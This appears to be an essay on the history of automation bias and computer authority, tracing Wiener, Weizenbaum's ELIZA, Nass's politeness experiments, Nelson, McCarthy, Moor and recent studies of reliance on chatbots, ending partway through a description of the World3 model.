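# Early critiques of computers as persuasive authorities and the origins of automation bias research

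## What computers were, and what their critics feared, from 1950 to 1985

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated cue, such as a warning light or an on-screen recommendation, instead of seeking and weighing the available information. Psychologists coined the term in the 1990s, but the worry behind it is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Between about 1950 and 1985, several critics argued that people trusted computers too much. They included the mathematician Norbert Wiener; the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA; the writer Ted Nelson, who distrusted the authority of computer simulations; and the philosopher James Moor, who worried about program choices that users never see.

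The critics made two main claims, that people accept computer output without checking it and that programs can steer people without their noticing. These are separate problems, because someone who checks every figure on a printout can still be led to the conclusion the programmer wanted if the programmer chose which figures to print. At first, the critics supported both claims mostly with argument and anecdote, and measurement came later.

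### How most people met computers

For most of this period, most people did not operate computers themselves. At a February 1965 panel included in Caltech's *Computers and Humanity*, a vice president of General Electric said about 18,000 computers were in use in the United States, a tenth of them in the federal government. Twenty years later, most Americans still did not use one directly. Brookings' *Whom to Protect and How* reproduces figures for 1985 showing that 25% of Americans used a computer at work, 15% had one at home, and 70% did neither.

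Everyone else encountered computers mostly through printed paper. In June 1971 interviewers questioned 1,030 people across Canada for the federal Department of Communications. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), by the Social Survey Research Centre, reports that 72% said something printed by a computer came into their homes, and about half of the sample named bills as an example. Only 13% reported direct contact with a computer, a term the interviewers left them to define. A bill showed a total but not the program that had produced it, and a customer who wanted to dispute the total had to argue with a clerk who had probably not seen the program either.

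People also met computers through officials who invoked them. *The Information of Machines and of Men* tells of a French member of parliament who was asked how his city would get certain families to give up their housing to families in need. "I shall ask I.B.M.," he answered, meaning that the machine would choose the families. Yet the manager of the buildings already knew the 20 or 25 families concerned. The difficulty was getting them to agree to move, and no calculation could help with that. This is a single anecdote from an unsympathetic witness, but it adds to the idea of uncritical acceptance, because the politician got out of an awkward question just by mentioning the machine, before it had produced any answer for people to believe.

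In February 1946 the US Army presented ENIAC, one of the first large electronic computers, to the press. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, analysed the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from the months that followed, and found references to brains, robots and wizards throughout. One Philadelphia paper announced a "30-Ton Electronic Brain" that thought faster than Einstein. The builders objected to this image. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, told a high-school student that a calculating machine can do only arithmetic, and that a person must first know which arithmetic it should carry out. The image persisted, helped by popular books such as Berkeley's *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949). Martin holds that the headlines shaped public attitudes for decades, which is plausible, though she did not study the people who read them.

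### Norbert Wiener's warnings

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His work on anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War led him and his colleagues to develop the science of information feedback systems, which he named cybernetics (Bynum, *Norbert Wiener's Vision*). His book *Cybernetics* came out in 1948. Within weeks, a Dominican friar, Father Dubarle, discussed it in *Le Monde* under a headline about a coming "machine à gouverner", a machine for governing. In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) treats this episode as the birth of a computer dystopia.

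Wiener gave his own first extended warning in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Americans, he wrote, had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. They would therefore admire how deftly a machine decided and seldom ask what "motives and principles" lay behind the decision. He warned that a machine that cannot learn follows instructions literally, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn might make decisions its owner would not have made. Wiener wanted people to examine the rules governing either kind of machine before letting it decide their conduct. He applied the same warning to bureaus, armies and corporations, which he called machines of flesh and blood. In a later edition he added that meetings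 with business managers had left him less pessimistic.

Ten years later, Wiener (1960) made a sharper argument, this one about time. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* disputes the assumption that people can always step in and change what a machine does because nothing comes out of it that they have not put in. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and chose the move with the highest total. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed the record of earlier games, and reset the weights to those that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had written the whole procedure but could not foresee its tactics.

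Wiener granted that people could, in principle, work out what such a machine was doing, but they might not finish until after it had acted, so that criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He did not think an off switch solved the problem, because a person needs information about when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signal about the position of his limbs. He also gave the example of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

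Even an alert and suspicious operator would fail in the same way if the machine ran fast enough. But Wiener also criticized people's character, most bluntly in "Machines Smarter Than Men?", an interview with *U.S. News & World Report* shortly before his death in 1964. He blamed "intellectual laziness" and a "worship of gadgetry", and said that people who left decisions to the machine, from laziness or cowardice, were in for trouble. This second complaint is the one psychologists could later test, because it predicts that people will fail to check even when they have the time and the means.

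Wiener himself did no such tests. He told the interviewer that people used computers intelligently in 10% of cases, but gave no count to support the figure. When asked whether industry was using automation unintelligently, he said that it most definitely was, but that examples were not his field. Many colleagues discounted his views on these subjects. The historian Steve Heims asked mathematicians and scientists about Wiener's social concerns, and Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* quotes the typical reply, that he had been a great mathematician and also an eccentric.

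### Five terms and a route planner

The critics' complaints mix several things that researchers now measure separately. A car's route planner can illustrate the differences. It is a *decision aid*, meaning a system that detects events or recommends actions to a person who makes the final decision, in this case a driver who can choose another route.

Suppose the planner recommends a road over a closed bridge, and a roadside sign announces the closure. A driver who passes the sign without reading it, because the planner seems to have settled the matter, shows *automation bias*, which means relying on a recommendation instead of checking the available information.

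Suppose there is no sign. The driver doubts a passenger who claims that the bridge is open, but believes the planner when it displays the same claim with no better grounds. This is *computer authority*, the readiness to accept a statement because a computer produced it, apart from the reasons given for it. Detecting it requires a comparison like this one, because a driver who trusts a planner after years of good directions may just be making sensible use of its record.

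*Persuasion* means changing what people believe or do through a message they can recognise as an attempt to influence them. If the route planner displays an advertisement for a toll road, with the minutes it would save, the driver can see what the advertiser wants and discount the claim. *Manipulation without awareness* is influence whose existence or direction the person does not notice. For example, the planner's maker takes a fee from the toll company and puts the toll road at the top of the list, while the driver assumes that the list runs from fastest to slowest. Every travel time on the screen may be correct, in which case a driver who checks them all will find no error. A cure for automation bias may therefore do nothing to prevent this kind of manipulation.

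### Lee's survey and the study of attitudes

The first research on public attitudes to computers was a survey by Robert Lee, which Martin dates to 1963. Lee published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970 as "Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution". He asked Americans how far they agreed with a series of statements, then looked for statements that people tended to answer alike. According to Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, he found two independent sets of beliefs, one about the computer as a beneficial tool for human purposes and the other about the computer as a relatively autonomous entity, an awesome thinking machine. The second set included statements that computers can think like a human being, that there is no limit to what they can do, and that they are so amazing that they "stagger your imagination".

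"Independent" means that a person's answers on the tool statements did little to predict the same person's answers on the thinking-machine statements. Someone could find computers useful for payrolls and also half believe that they thought. Lee's result suggests that awe and practical use were compatible, although the critics tended to write as if they were rival attitudes. His wording is somewhat suspect, however, because some of the statements referred to "electronic brain machines", repeating the image whose hold on the public the questionnaire was measuring.

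The Canadian survey of 1971 gives a fair idea of how far public awe of computers went. Of its 1,030 respondents, 53% agreed that there is almost no limit to what computers can do. On whether computers can make some important decisions better than people, 35% agreed and 50% disagreed. Only 14% agreed that computers can think the way humans can, while 77% disagreed. Respondents split evenly, 45% to 45%, on whether computers are "extremely accurate and exact". This surprised the Social Survey Research Centre, because 64% had never come across a computer error in anything that came to their homes. The even split suggests that the public did not accept computer output uncritically.

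More worryingly, participants in the Montreal part of the small preliminary study thought of computer information as "unbiased". This part consisted of two discussion groups and five individual interviews. The researchers attributed the belief to the machine's impersonal image, which let people overlook the bias of a programmer they could not see. They warned that such a small sample gave only a general indication. Still, the study is an early record of ordinary people holding the belief that would make it possible to influence them without their noticing.

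Later surveys produced mixed results. When Morrison repeated Lee's survey with Australian students, in work published in 1983, fear of unemployment, dehumanisation and the computer's power over individual lives replaced the beneficial tool as the strongest factor. Zoltan and Chapanis, who questioned accountants, lawyers, pharmacists and physicians in Baltimore, found in 1982 that a factor much like Lee's beneficial tool still came first, with a dehumanising computer second. Ahl (1976), in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, reported 843 mostly optimistic answers from the United States and Germany, with about 85% saying that computers would improve education. But he had gathered them through a computing magazine, and a third of the respondents had training or experience with computers. He also raised the influence of computers on elections, a danger he believed no earlier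 survey had asked about.

None of these surveys could show whether people act on their attitudes. Noble and O'Connor encountered this problem in 1984, when they questioned users of a new computer catalogue in an Australian university library. Across 271 usable sets of answers, distrust of computers in general varied widely, yet 95.6% of respondents accepted the catalogue. Wagman (1983), in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, complained that writing on the computer's psychological effects was still "primarily polemic". To find out whether attributing a message to a computer changes what people believe, researchers had to vary the stated source and keep the message the same. Those experiments, and later ones on persuasion by computer, developed alongside the surveys.

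### The study of pilots and operators

Since the start of the period, another group of researchers had been studying how people work with machines, for practical reasons and mostly without reference to the public. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) begins its history with Paul Fitts, whose 1951 list set out which tasks suit people and which suit machines. The list was based on the assumption that a designer would divide the work once, permanently. By 1978 Sheridan and Verplank were describing what they called supervisory control, in which the operator manages a physical process through a computer, and they had a scale for how much authority the machine holds. By then the operator's job was largely to monitor, and engineers had to ask how well people could do it.

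In 1980 Wiener and Curry took up that question for the flight deck and the accidents that automation could cause there. This was Earl Wiener, an aviation psychologist, not Norbert Wiener, who had died sixteen years earlier. There is little evidence that Norbert's remarks about gadget worship led anyone to study inattentive pilots. In the same history, Hancock writes that work on machines that adapt to their operators "owes much to the pioneers of the cybernetic revolution", but that debt is to the theory of feedback.

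Raja Parasuraman, who wrote on adaptive systems from 1987, gave the field two of its lasting terms in a 1997 paper with Victor Riley: *misuse*, relying on automation too much, and *disuse*, relying on it too little. The critics had written mainly about misuse. Engineers consider both to be failures, since a pilot who switches off a reliable warning system is also in danger. The distinction has carried over to research on chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) starts from it, and treats overreliance as something a person does, such as adopting a wrong output, separate from trust, which is a state of mind and all that Lee's questionnaire could measure.

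## ELIZA and the impression that a program understands

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote about how programs impress people before he built one that could hold a conversation. In 1962, while he worked at General Electric, the trade magazine *Datamation* published his short article "How to make a computer appear intelligent". It set out a simple strategy for a program to play gomoku, a board game in which players try to line up five stones. Weizenbaum was less interested in how well the program played than in the "wonderful illusion of spontaneity" it gave.

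*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) reprints the attack on artificial intelligence that opens Weizenbaum's article. Weizenbaum borrowed an idea from Marvin Minsky, a leading researcher in the field: people call a program's behaviour intelligent while they cannot see how it comes about, and feel a little fooled once they can. He concluded that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people. He proposed measuring a program's success by multiplying the percentage of observers it fooled by the time they took to catch on. He was probably half joking, but an experimenter could have measured both quantities.

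Weizenbaum later said that the article had helped establish him as a "charlatan or con man". In the same interview, quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he pointed out that he had explained the trick well enough for anybody to write the program. He gave the same kind of explanation for his next program.

### How the DOCTOR script worked

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program on a shared computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that printed a reply in English to whatever a person typed at a remote typewriter. The program produced its replies by running *scripts*, lists of keywords with rules attached. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers. Therapists of that school encourage clients to do most of the talking, so a script can keep up much of the conversation by turning the client's own words into questions.

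Weizenbaum printed the full script as an appendix to *ELIZA*, and it is short enough to follow by hand. Suppose someone types "Well, my sister thinks I am lazy."

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. It reaches the comma without finding one, so it deletes "Well". (If it had already found a keyword, it would have deleted everything after the comma instead.)
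2. During the scan it swaps the first and second person. "My" becomes "your", "I" becomes "you" and "am" becomes "are", which leaves "your sister thinks you are lazy".
3. It compares the ranks of the keywords. "My" has a rank of 2, while "I" and "am" have none, which counts as 0. The program therefore uses the rules that belong to "my".
4. It tries to *decompose* the sentence, meaning to cut it up according to a pattern. The first pattern for "my" is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and /FAMILY for any word that the script tags as a relative. "Sister" has that tag, so the pattern fits, and the fifth part of the sentence is "thinks you are lazy".
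5. It *reassembles* a reply from a template. This pattern has four templates, and the program takes them in turn to avoid repeating itself. The first is simply "Tell me more about your family". The second is "Who else in your family", followed by the fifth part, which gives "Who else in your family thinks you are lazy".

If the sentence had not mentioned a relative, the program would have moved on to its second pattern for "my", which matches any sentence containing "your".

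Suppose the person types "It rained all day." None of these words is a keyword, so the program may print a stock remark such as "Please go on", or it may print a reply it stored earlier. Whenever "my" is the top keyword in a sentence, the program makes a second reply from that sentence and saves it for a time when it finds no keyword. It might now print "Earlier you said your sister thinks you are lazy". To the person at the typewriter, this might look like a therapist who has been thinking about the sister and sees some connection with the rain, but the program printed it because it found no keyword in the sentence about rain.

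No step requires any information about what a sister or laziness is. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords. He admitted that the script contained a few crude guesses about people. For example, "everybody" outranks "I" because a person who says that everybody laughed at him usually has someone particular in mind. "Computer" and "machine" have the highest rank in the script, 50. A patient who mentions either one is therefore likely to be asked whether computers worry him, even if the rest of the sentence is about his mother.

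Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can seem to know almost nothing without losing the patient's confidence. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker and may be false even when the psychiatrist is human. The speaker then credits the other party with knowledge and insight, and makes excuses for odd replies until there are too many and the impression collapses.

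### Anecdotes from the typewriter

Weizenbaum's evidence that people believed the program understood them is thin. The 1966 paper says that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. It does not say how many, or how he tried to convince them.

The best-known story comes from Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that she would be talking to a machine. She asked to try it one day and, after typing a few sentences, asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum called this an anecdote and thought it showed the illusion of understanding. But someone writing a diary might also ask for privacy without imagining that the diary understood, and the secretary may just not have wanted her employer to read what the typewriter printed.

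According to the same paper, people about to use DOCTOR for the first time were told to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. When they did, the replies quickly got worse. This instruction makes every such observation harder to interpret, because an intimate tone in these conversations may show only that people followed it well.

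Weizenbaum made his strongest statement in his 1976 book. He wrote that he had been startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR, and that he had not realised how short an exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *The Limits of Computation* quotes both passages but dates the second to 1967, which makes it look like a contemporary report. In the 1967 paper, he wrote only of an illusion. The difference matters because a delusion is a false belief, and by Weizenbaum's own account the secretary had the facts right. Even so, the stories gave the *ELIZA effect* its name. In 1995 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the effect as people's susceptibility to reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into words strung together by computers.

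Weizenbaum had a better demonstration that used readers as its subjects. Both papers print a conversation in which a young woman complains about men, her boyfriend and her father. In 1967 he told readers who had found it smooth and natural that they had gone a long way toward verifying his point. Each of the program's replies except the last responded only to the line just before it, so the readers had supplied the continuity themselves. Anyone can repeat this exercise, and it shows that people put coherence into a conversation, but a reader can do so while knowing that the program has understood nothing.

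Weizenbaum argued in 1967 that, by the strictest standard, no human being understands any other, since that would mean sharing the other's entire experience. He thought understanding only had to be good enough for some purpose, and he did not conclude that machines could never achieve it. He objected that DOCTOR kept a conversation going by concealing its failures, and he wanted programs that would reveal them. A new version of ELIZA did so. When a user asked for the area of a ball, it asked whether a ball was a circle and, when told no, whether it was a sphere, before calculating the answer.

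### The experiments Weizenbaum proposed

Weizenbaum had already written in his 1966 paper that the credibility of machine output to humans "demands investigation", because people were increasingly making important decisions in response to it. He compared a person interpreting a computer's output to a person conversing with ELIZA, since both must keep judging whether to believe the machine. ELIZA showed how easily a program could create "the illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility".

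The words "hence perhaps" join two different responses, feeling that a program has understood a remark about one's sister and accepting its advice about her. DOCTOR could hardly be used to test whether people would accept a program's advice, because it almost never produced a statement that a person could believe or doubt.

Weizenbaum sketched experiments. In one, people would believe that a human at a typewriter in another room was writing the replies. The experimenter would then degrade the program step by step to find when they stopped believing this. In another, people would know from the start that they were dealing with a machine, and the experimenter would find out what the conversation led them to believe about it. He also asked how much depended on the initial instructions, a question worth asking about his own subjects, who were playing a role.

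Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a computer prints, and never set out to invent a chatbot. Part of his evidence is the ELIZA paper's title, which calls it a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine. He also cites Weizenbaum's interest in the observer in the 1962 article, and a signed outline in Weizenbaum's archives at MIT for a companion paper on experiments with ELIZA. The outline starts from the observation that people can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

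The outline is the best of this evidence because it shows that Weizenbaum had planned experiments in some detail. It does not prove that he built the program to run them, since he could have thought of them afterward. He gave a simpler explanation when the writer Pamela McCorduck interviewed him for her history of artificial intelligence, saying that he wanted a setting where the program's ignorance would not spoil the illusion. Shrager presents his account as a hypothesis.

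Whatever he intended, Weizenbaum never ran the experiments. His colleagues at MIT developed ELIZA further, mainly for teaching. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use it to study communication, reasoning that a program could hold one side of a conversation constant while they observed the other. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who was interested in how people make sense of a machine's replies, worked with this group for a time but never published the research.

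Shrager also disagrees with Weizenbaum's 1976 account of the illusion. He sees it as a product of the ordinary process by which people give meaning to whatever they encounter, not as an abnormal error. This process often goes wrong, and people usually correct it without trouble. If he is right, people can feel that ELIZA understood them and still judge well what to believe.

### Are people polite to computers?

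In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University began the experiments that came closest to Weizenbaum's proposal. They shared its subject but started from the rules of behaviour between people, not from ELIZA. Reeves and Nass (1996) explain the idea with an example. If a writer rings to ask how you liked their book, you will probably say it was fine, but you may be franker if someone else asks. The Stanford group wanted to know whether people would be polite to a computer in the same way.

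For the best-known study, published in 1994, they recruited 30 Stanford undergraduates. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the group's name for its theory.) Each student sat at a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. It then gave a 12-question test, told every student that 8 answers were right, and displayed praise for its own teaching. Afterwards the students rated the computer on a list of adjectives. Ten did so on the same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten on paper. The experimenters kept human touches to a minimum, using no faces or voices and writing "this computer" instead of "I".

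Students who rated the machine on that same machine gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.5 from those who rated it on the other machine. The difference is very large for such a small change, but it is based on 20 people. Ratings given on the same machine also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

Other studies applied the same method to other social rules. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave 48 people computers with a "dominant" or "submissive" manner to test whether people prefer a computer whose personality resembles their own, as they tend to with other people. The researchers reported that people responded to the computers as they would to similar humans.

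Nass and his colleagues changed their explanation. Nass (1992) said in *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford, that even computer-sophisticated people "exhibit anthropomorphism", which normally means ascribing human characteristics to the machine. By 2000 Nass and Moon had rejected that explanation. They held that people apply social rules mindlessly, out of overlearned habit, without believing that the computer has feelings. Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary argument that the reaction is automatic because, for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive and usually human. This theory implies that everyone should react this way, regardless of their experience with computers.

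Heyselaar tested that by repeating the politeness study at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She followed the original scripts but left out the paper questionnaire, and she had 132 participants, while the original comparison had 20. The average rating was 5.7 on both the same machine and the other one. The difference in variation also disappeared.

This is good evidence against the claim that politeness to computers is automatic and permanent, but weaker evidence about why the effect disappeared. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a machine socially only while the technology is new. That fits her result, but she did not test a new technology alongside the old one. The 1994 effect was estimated from 20 people, so it may have been much smaller than it looked, or absent. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers are connected, and so were polite on both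 machines. Consistent with that, both of her averages are close to the original polite score of 5.6 and well above the frank score of 4.5. But comparing students in different countries nearly 30 years apart is risky, so I don't think this settles the question.

Other experiments varied what people believed about their partner, much as Weizenbaum had suggested. In 2003 Shechtman and Horowitz had people converse by text with a computer that gave scripted replies, and told some of them that the replies came from a person in the room next door. Those who believed they were talking to a person made far more effort to build a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) similarly found that people worked harder to engage or appease an interviewer they took for human, and that the supposed computer "did not merit equivalent social status". *One size fits all?* reports that participants did not show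 robots the consideration they show to other people, even after the researchers had adapted the task.

These results show that what people believe about their partner matters a great deal, which a theory of pure habit has trouble explaining. People may still respond socially to machines to some degree, being a little polite to a computer and much more polite to a person. Attempts to find out whether habit or sincere belief drives social responses have had mixed results, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies*. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the habit theory will hold for chatbots because they are still new, but this is not a finding.

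### From social response to belief

The original politeness study measured what people were willing to say to a computer. Even if its result was sound, it would not show that people believe what computers tell them. The Stanford group interpreted the students' high ratings as politeness, which here meant saying one thing while thinking another. If the students had sincerely thought better of the machine in front of them, their ratings would have been honest opinions rather than white lies. To test belief, an experimenter has to give people a statement or a piece of advice and see what they do with it.

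In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) studied 410 adults in the United States. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, the screen showed a choice attributed to ChatGPT, and the participant could switch. The choices came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, which let the researchers control the advice. Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten belonged to *intelligence*, such as reasoning, knowing and planning, and ten to *experience*, such as happiness, fear and guilt. Participants answered a separate question about whether ChatGPT was conscious.

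When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Attributing more intelligence to ChatGPT was strongly associated with switching more often, while attributing more experience to it was associated with switching slightly less often. Belief in its consciousness was not associated with following its advice. The data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Yet people who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general, so measuring trust only by questionnaire would have led to the opposite conclusion.

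Weizenbaum was half right to suggest that the illusion of understanding might make a program's judgment seem credible. Accepting a program's judgment is associated with the impression that it can reason and knows things, but not with the impression that it has feelings. DOCTOR encouraged both impressions by seeming to follow what people said and by telling unhappy patients that it was sorry to hear it.

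The study found correlations, so it cannot show that seeing intelligence in ChatGPT caused people to take its advice. Someone who had found ChatGPT useful before might rate it as intelligent and follow it for the same reason. People who switched were not necessarily gullible, since the advice was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' first answers, and switching left their accuracy unchanged. But people who received better advice did not follow it more, which suggests that they relied on a general impression of ChatGPT rather than the quality of its answers.

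To show that the impression of understanding causes reliance, researchers would have to change the impression and measure whether reliance changes. It is unclear how easily they can change the impression. Kim, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion video affected which mental capacities people attributed to the models. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that described the technology in either human or computational terms, and found no effect. Participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, and below all of them except robots for experience. Perhaps a video works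 better than a news story, or perhaps the word "companion" suggests a relationship that a description in human terms does not.

Age also seems to matter. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested 1,530 American adults with a simulated chatbot that used either text alone or text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "The system". Adults aged 18 to 26 anthropomorphised it consistently less than older generations. This fits Heyselaar's proposal that familiarity weakens the impression, although generations differ in many other ways.

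Colombatto and colleagues collected their data in July and August 2024, using questions about the populations of countries. Emotion does not help answer such questions. They suggest that a capacity for emotion could matter more than intelligence when people seek advice about relationships or mental health. People brought those subjects to DOCTOR, and the link between feeling understood and taking advice about them remains largely untested.

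## How computer output makes human decisions hard to question

People could stop using ELIZA whenever they liked, but they had less choice about the computers that companies, government offices and armies used. In the early 1970s, three critics argued that these computers made human decisions hard to question. Their arguments don't depend on anyone imagining that the computer understands anything. Ted Nelson thought that people used the computer as an excuse. Joseph Weizenbaum thought that some programs had grown so large that no one could answer for what they did. Christopher Freeman, an economist at the University of Sussex, thought that assumptions gained unearned respect once someone had run them through a computer.

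### Nelson and "cybercrud"

In *The crafting of media*, Nelson (1970) proposed the word *cybercrud* for "putting things over on people using computers". One of his examples was the frequent claim that "the computer has to have it that way", when somebody could have programmed it very differently.

He starts from the fact that a computer is an all-purpose machine, which does not itself require any particular form, deadline or account number. If a company's system requires one, somebody at the company or its supplier chose that requirement. Most customers do not know this, because the industry has made its machines seem incomprehensible. When they are told that the computer requires something, they therefore mistake a person's decision for a technical necessity, and give up or get angry at the machine.

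Reprogramming takes time and money, so a clerk who says that the computer won't accept a form may be telling the truth about the only program in the office. But the company chose that program and could pay to change it, so the same excuse can be false when the company gives it.

Nelson's view of computer people's motives softened. In 1970 he accused computer companies of conning customers into believing that ungainly systems had to be that way. In *Computer Lib*, Nelson (1974) described a "priesthood" of computer people who hoarded knowledge much as doctors and lawyers do, and who mostly didn't want to be bothered with questions. He told the public to direct their anger at the people who make inconvenient systems, not at "computers" in the abstract, and to hold sit-ins if necessary. This advice matters most if people blame the machine instead of its owners. Nelson did not test whether they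 do, though later experiments on shifting responsibility did, and his 1970 essay describes no actual cases.

Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes a case in which a military leader blamed computers for a human decision. In 1973 Americans learned that the Pentagon's computers had turned reports of secret air strikes on Cambodia into reports of strikes on South Vietnam. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that the military had become "slaves to these damned computers". But people had decided to falsify the reports and had set up the computers to do it. Weizenbaum added that some high officials with access to the secret reports had believed them because they came from the computer. If he was right, military leaders could use the computer as an excuse, and its output also misled some officials.

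### Weizenbaum and programs that no one understands

Weizenbaum's main argument did not depend on anyone making excuses. He first set it out in the journal *Science*, where Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Some programs rest on an explicit theory. If a user of Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, thinks that a result is wrong, and there is no programming error, the user must be disagreeing with a particular piece of mathematics. Other programs are patchworks of techniques that programmers strung together because they worked. His examples were the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games at the Pentagon.
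2. Teams build these patchworks over many years, and most of the people who wrote the code have moved on before anyone uses the finished system. By then no person or small group understands the whole.
3. The organisation then makes decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly. Nobody can safely change the rules either, since any large alteration is likely to stop the program from working.
4. To challenge a decision, a person needs a reason to disagree with or an author to hold responsible. These systems supply neither, so no one is responsible for "what the machine says".

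Weizenbaum gave the example of his father, who used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine the person who wrote it, work out their values and disagree.

The second step draws partly on Norbert Wiener. Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's 1960 warning that criticism of a machine may come too late to be of use, and called the article "remarkably prescient". Wiener had worried mainly about machines that act faster than people can think, but the problem Weizenbaum described could just as well arise with a slow program if everyone who wrote it had changed jobs.

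The fourth step is the weakest. Officials who do not understand a program can still be held responsible for choosing to rely on it. Weizenbaum partly conceded this when he accused policy makers of abdicating, since only people with responsibility can abdicate it. People can also dispute a program's output without understanding the program, if they have some other way to check it. An officer, for example, can compare a list of targets with aerial photographs. The argument does establish that challenging the output becomes harder, because the challenger has to find independent evidence instead of pointing to a bad reason.

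He offered little evidence of his own about the military systems. The only failure he described in any detail was a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons on 11 September 1971. People had traced this ordinary mistake to its cause, so it does not show what happens when nobody can find the cause of a failure.

Weizenbaum's 1976 book repeated the argument at greater length. It added that since we have no way of making computers wise, we ought not to give them tasks that demand wisdom, such as judging and psychotherapy. This objection is separate from the one about patchworks, because it would also rule out using a small, tidy program that everybody understood for such work.

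### McCarthy's and Moor's replies

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and directed Stanford's AI laboratory, reviewed Weizenbaum's book in 1976 under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He called it moralistic and incoherent, and warned that moralizing that is "both vehement and vague" invites abuse by authorities. He answered Weizenbaum's objection to computer psychotherapy by arguing that using such a program would be moral if it cured people, although he doubted that computer science was capable of producing one.

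McCarthy answers the rule about wisdom well, since that rule forbids a treatment regardless of whether it works, but he doesn't answer the complaint about responsibility. A therapy program might cure most of its patients and still leave the ones it harmed with nobody to complain to.

James Moor made a more careful reply in "Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?" (1979). He argued that people should judge a computer's competence empirically, much as they judge a human decision maker's, by examining its record and the justification for its decisions. Whether to let a competent computer decide still depends on what people value, and Moor held that people should keep decisions about their basic goals and values for themselves. On his view, a program might one day predict better than a judge which prisoners will offend again, but people would still have to decide how much a sentence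 should punish and how much it should reform.

Under Moor's test, people can justifiably trust one of Weizenbaum's patchworks, a program that nobody can fully explain, if it has a long record of being right. But the test requires a record that someone can compile, and nobody could compile one for a Pentagon war game about a nuclear exchange or, in 1972, for a forecast of the year 2100.

### What *The Limits to Growth* put into the computer

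That year the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* presented such a forecast. The Club, an informal international group of scientists, business people and officials, had sponsored an MIT team that included Donella and Dennis Meadows. The team's computer model, World3, simulated population, industry, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

World3 keeps accounts. For each step forward in time, it calculates every quantity from its previous value and from whatever has flowed in or out. For population, and a step of one year, the rule amounts to

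*population next year = population this year + births − deaths*.

Births and deaths depend on other quantities in the model. Pollution, for instance, affects deaths through a multiplier. If food and medical services would give people a life expectancy of 60 years and the pollution multiplier is 0.9, the model uses 54 years.

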